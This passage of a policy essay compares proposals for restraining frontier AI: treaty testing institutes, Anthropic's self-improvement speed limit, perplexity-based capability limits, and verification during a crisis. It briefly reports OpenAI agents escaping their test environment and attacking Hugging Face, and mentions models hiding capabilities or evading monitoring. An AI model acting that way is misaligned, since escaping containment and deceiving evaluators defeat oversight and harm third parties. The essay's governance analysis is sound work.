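Governments that disagree about the danger could sign such a treaty, because a government that expects every model to pass gives up little. But it is hard to know when a model has failed. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests can't certify a model as safe, and that rewording a test can change the result significantly. They describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to use tests that would clearly justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Such a trial might convince a sceptical minister, but it could take months, and a company would want to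 keep training in the meantime.

The institutes could instead make developers prove that the risk is below a fixed level. American nuclear regulators aim for less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. Engineers can estimate this risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable figures for an AI system that might be hiding what it can do, so the institutes would either stop nearly everything or accept guesses, depending on how strict they were.

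Each institute would probably test models from its own country, because companies and governments wouldn't want foreigners to see the most sensitive details. Other members would then have to accept its findings. A government that badly wanted a particular model could pressure its own testers, so the treaty would be least effective against governments' highest priorities. When the proposal appeared in 2025, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

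Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty needs both the United States and China to be effective. Without China, members could still audit their own companies, and the institutes would gain practice in judging dangerous models. That experience would be useful in a halt, even if no institute had ever ordered a pause.

### Asking companies to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on limits. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

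Anthropic committed to the first step alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and set a speed limit on self-improving AI, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

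In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

The delay is shorter than the waiting period, because the previous model can continue the research. Suppose each model does AI research twice as fast as the one before. In 14 days, the old model does what the new one would have done in seven, so the company loses a week. Over six generations of models, 14-day waits add up to a delay of about six weeks, and waits of 60 to 90 days add up to six to nine months.

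The longer version would therefore be a real restraint, but it could also use up most of the American lead over China. Amodei would keep export controls in place to protect that lead. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute response to an earlier essay of his, argues that rules for risks this large must extend beyond a democratic coalition, and proposes talks on verification at the United Nations.

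Companies have shown that they will pause briefly on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Longer voluntary pauses are harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A shared limit on the pace of development would suit the leading company better than its competitors, so someone other than the companies needs to set the rules.

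### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers could pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism seems too harsh if independent assessors judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, but about right if each company judges its own.

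OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If the model gives the correct next word fragment a geometric average probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. The "loss" that researchers usually report is the logarithm of perplexity.

Unlike the computation caps in the halt plans, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as training becomes more efficient. A company that learned to train equally good models with a tenth of the computation could stay far below a FLOP cap, but it would still reach a perplexity limit at the same model quality. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to computation alone for roughly this reason. Inspectors can count chips from outside, but to measure perplexity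 they would need access to the model itself, which is easy to get for Chinese models with downloadable weights and impossible for secret ones.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") describes these drawbacks.

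One problem with a limit on loss is that loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

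Kaplan also thinks a company could change its training to make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong arguments against using perplexity as the only limit. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The last measure matters most for a halt, but it is the hardest for a foreign government to check. A sensible limit might combine perplexity with a cap on the computation used in reinforcement learning, which would leave companies fewer ways around either.

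Both companies' proposals would leave AI more capable by the time a halt began, so governments would have to control more strictly how people run it. The proposals would still help if the alternative was no restraint, especially if a treaty used the same evaluators and measurements.

### A deal made in a crisis

Some people who work on verification expect the decisive moment to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, when Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the main decisions in thirteen days. In their scenario, an alarmed president would call an emergency meeting with his security advisers and the heads of the AI companies. Officials would hurriedly decide what to do about self-improving AI, security, testing and China. The companies would sign a nominally voluntary charter, and the United States would make an interim deal with China. Verification of that deal would have to rely on spies,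 satellites, inspectors and export records. Two later phases would devote far more money and staff to verification.

The Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that countries can improvise ways to verify an agreement when inspectors are refused entry. In 1962, Fidel Castro would not let inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews uncovered missiles on the decks of departing ships for American forces to see and photograph. But a forbidden training run is much harder to recognise than a missile on a ship, so an interim AI deal would probably have to require many large clusters to be shut down completely.

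Supporters of this sequence estimate that fewer than a hundred people work full-time on verifying advanced AI, and that a deal might increase that number a hundredfold or more. They would therefore leave elaborate chip security and cryptographic proofs until after a deal, and first concentrate on inspection rules, chip records and heat monitoring, which a president could use immediately.

That is the right priority for a small field, but some of the slower work should not wait. Secure chips could take three to seven years to develop and install, and extra money can shorten that only somewhat. If this work began only after an interim deal, the deal might have to rely for years on checks meant to last months.

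The same people also want officials to decide in advance what the United States would do if Beijing refused. Otherwise, a president could announce a pause in the first week and lift it a year later.
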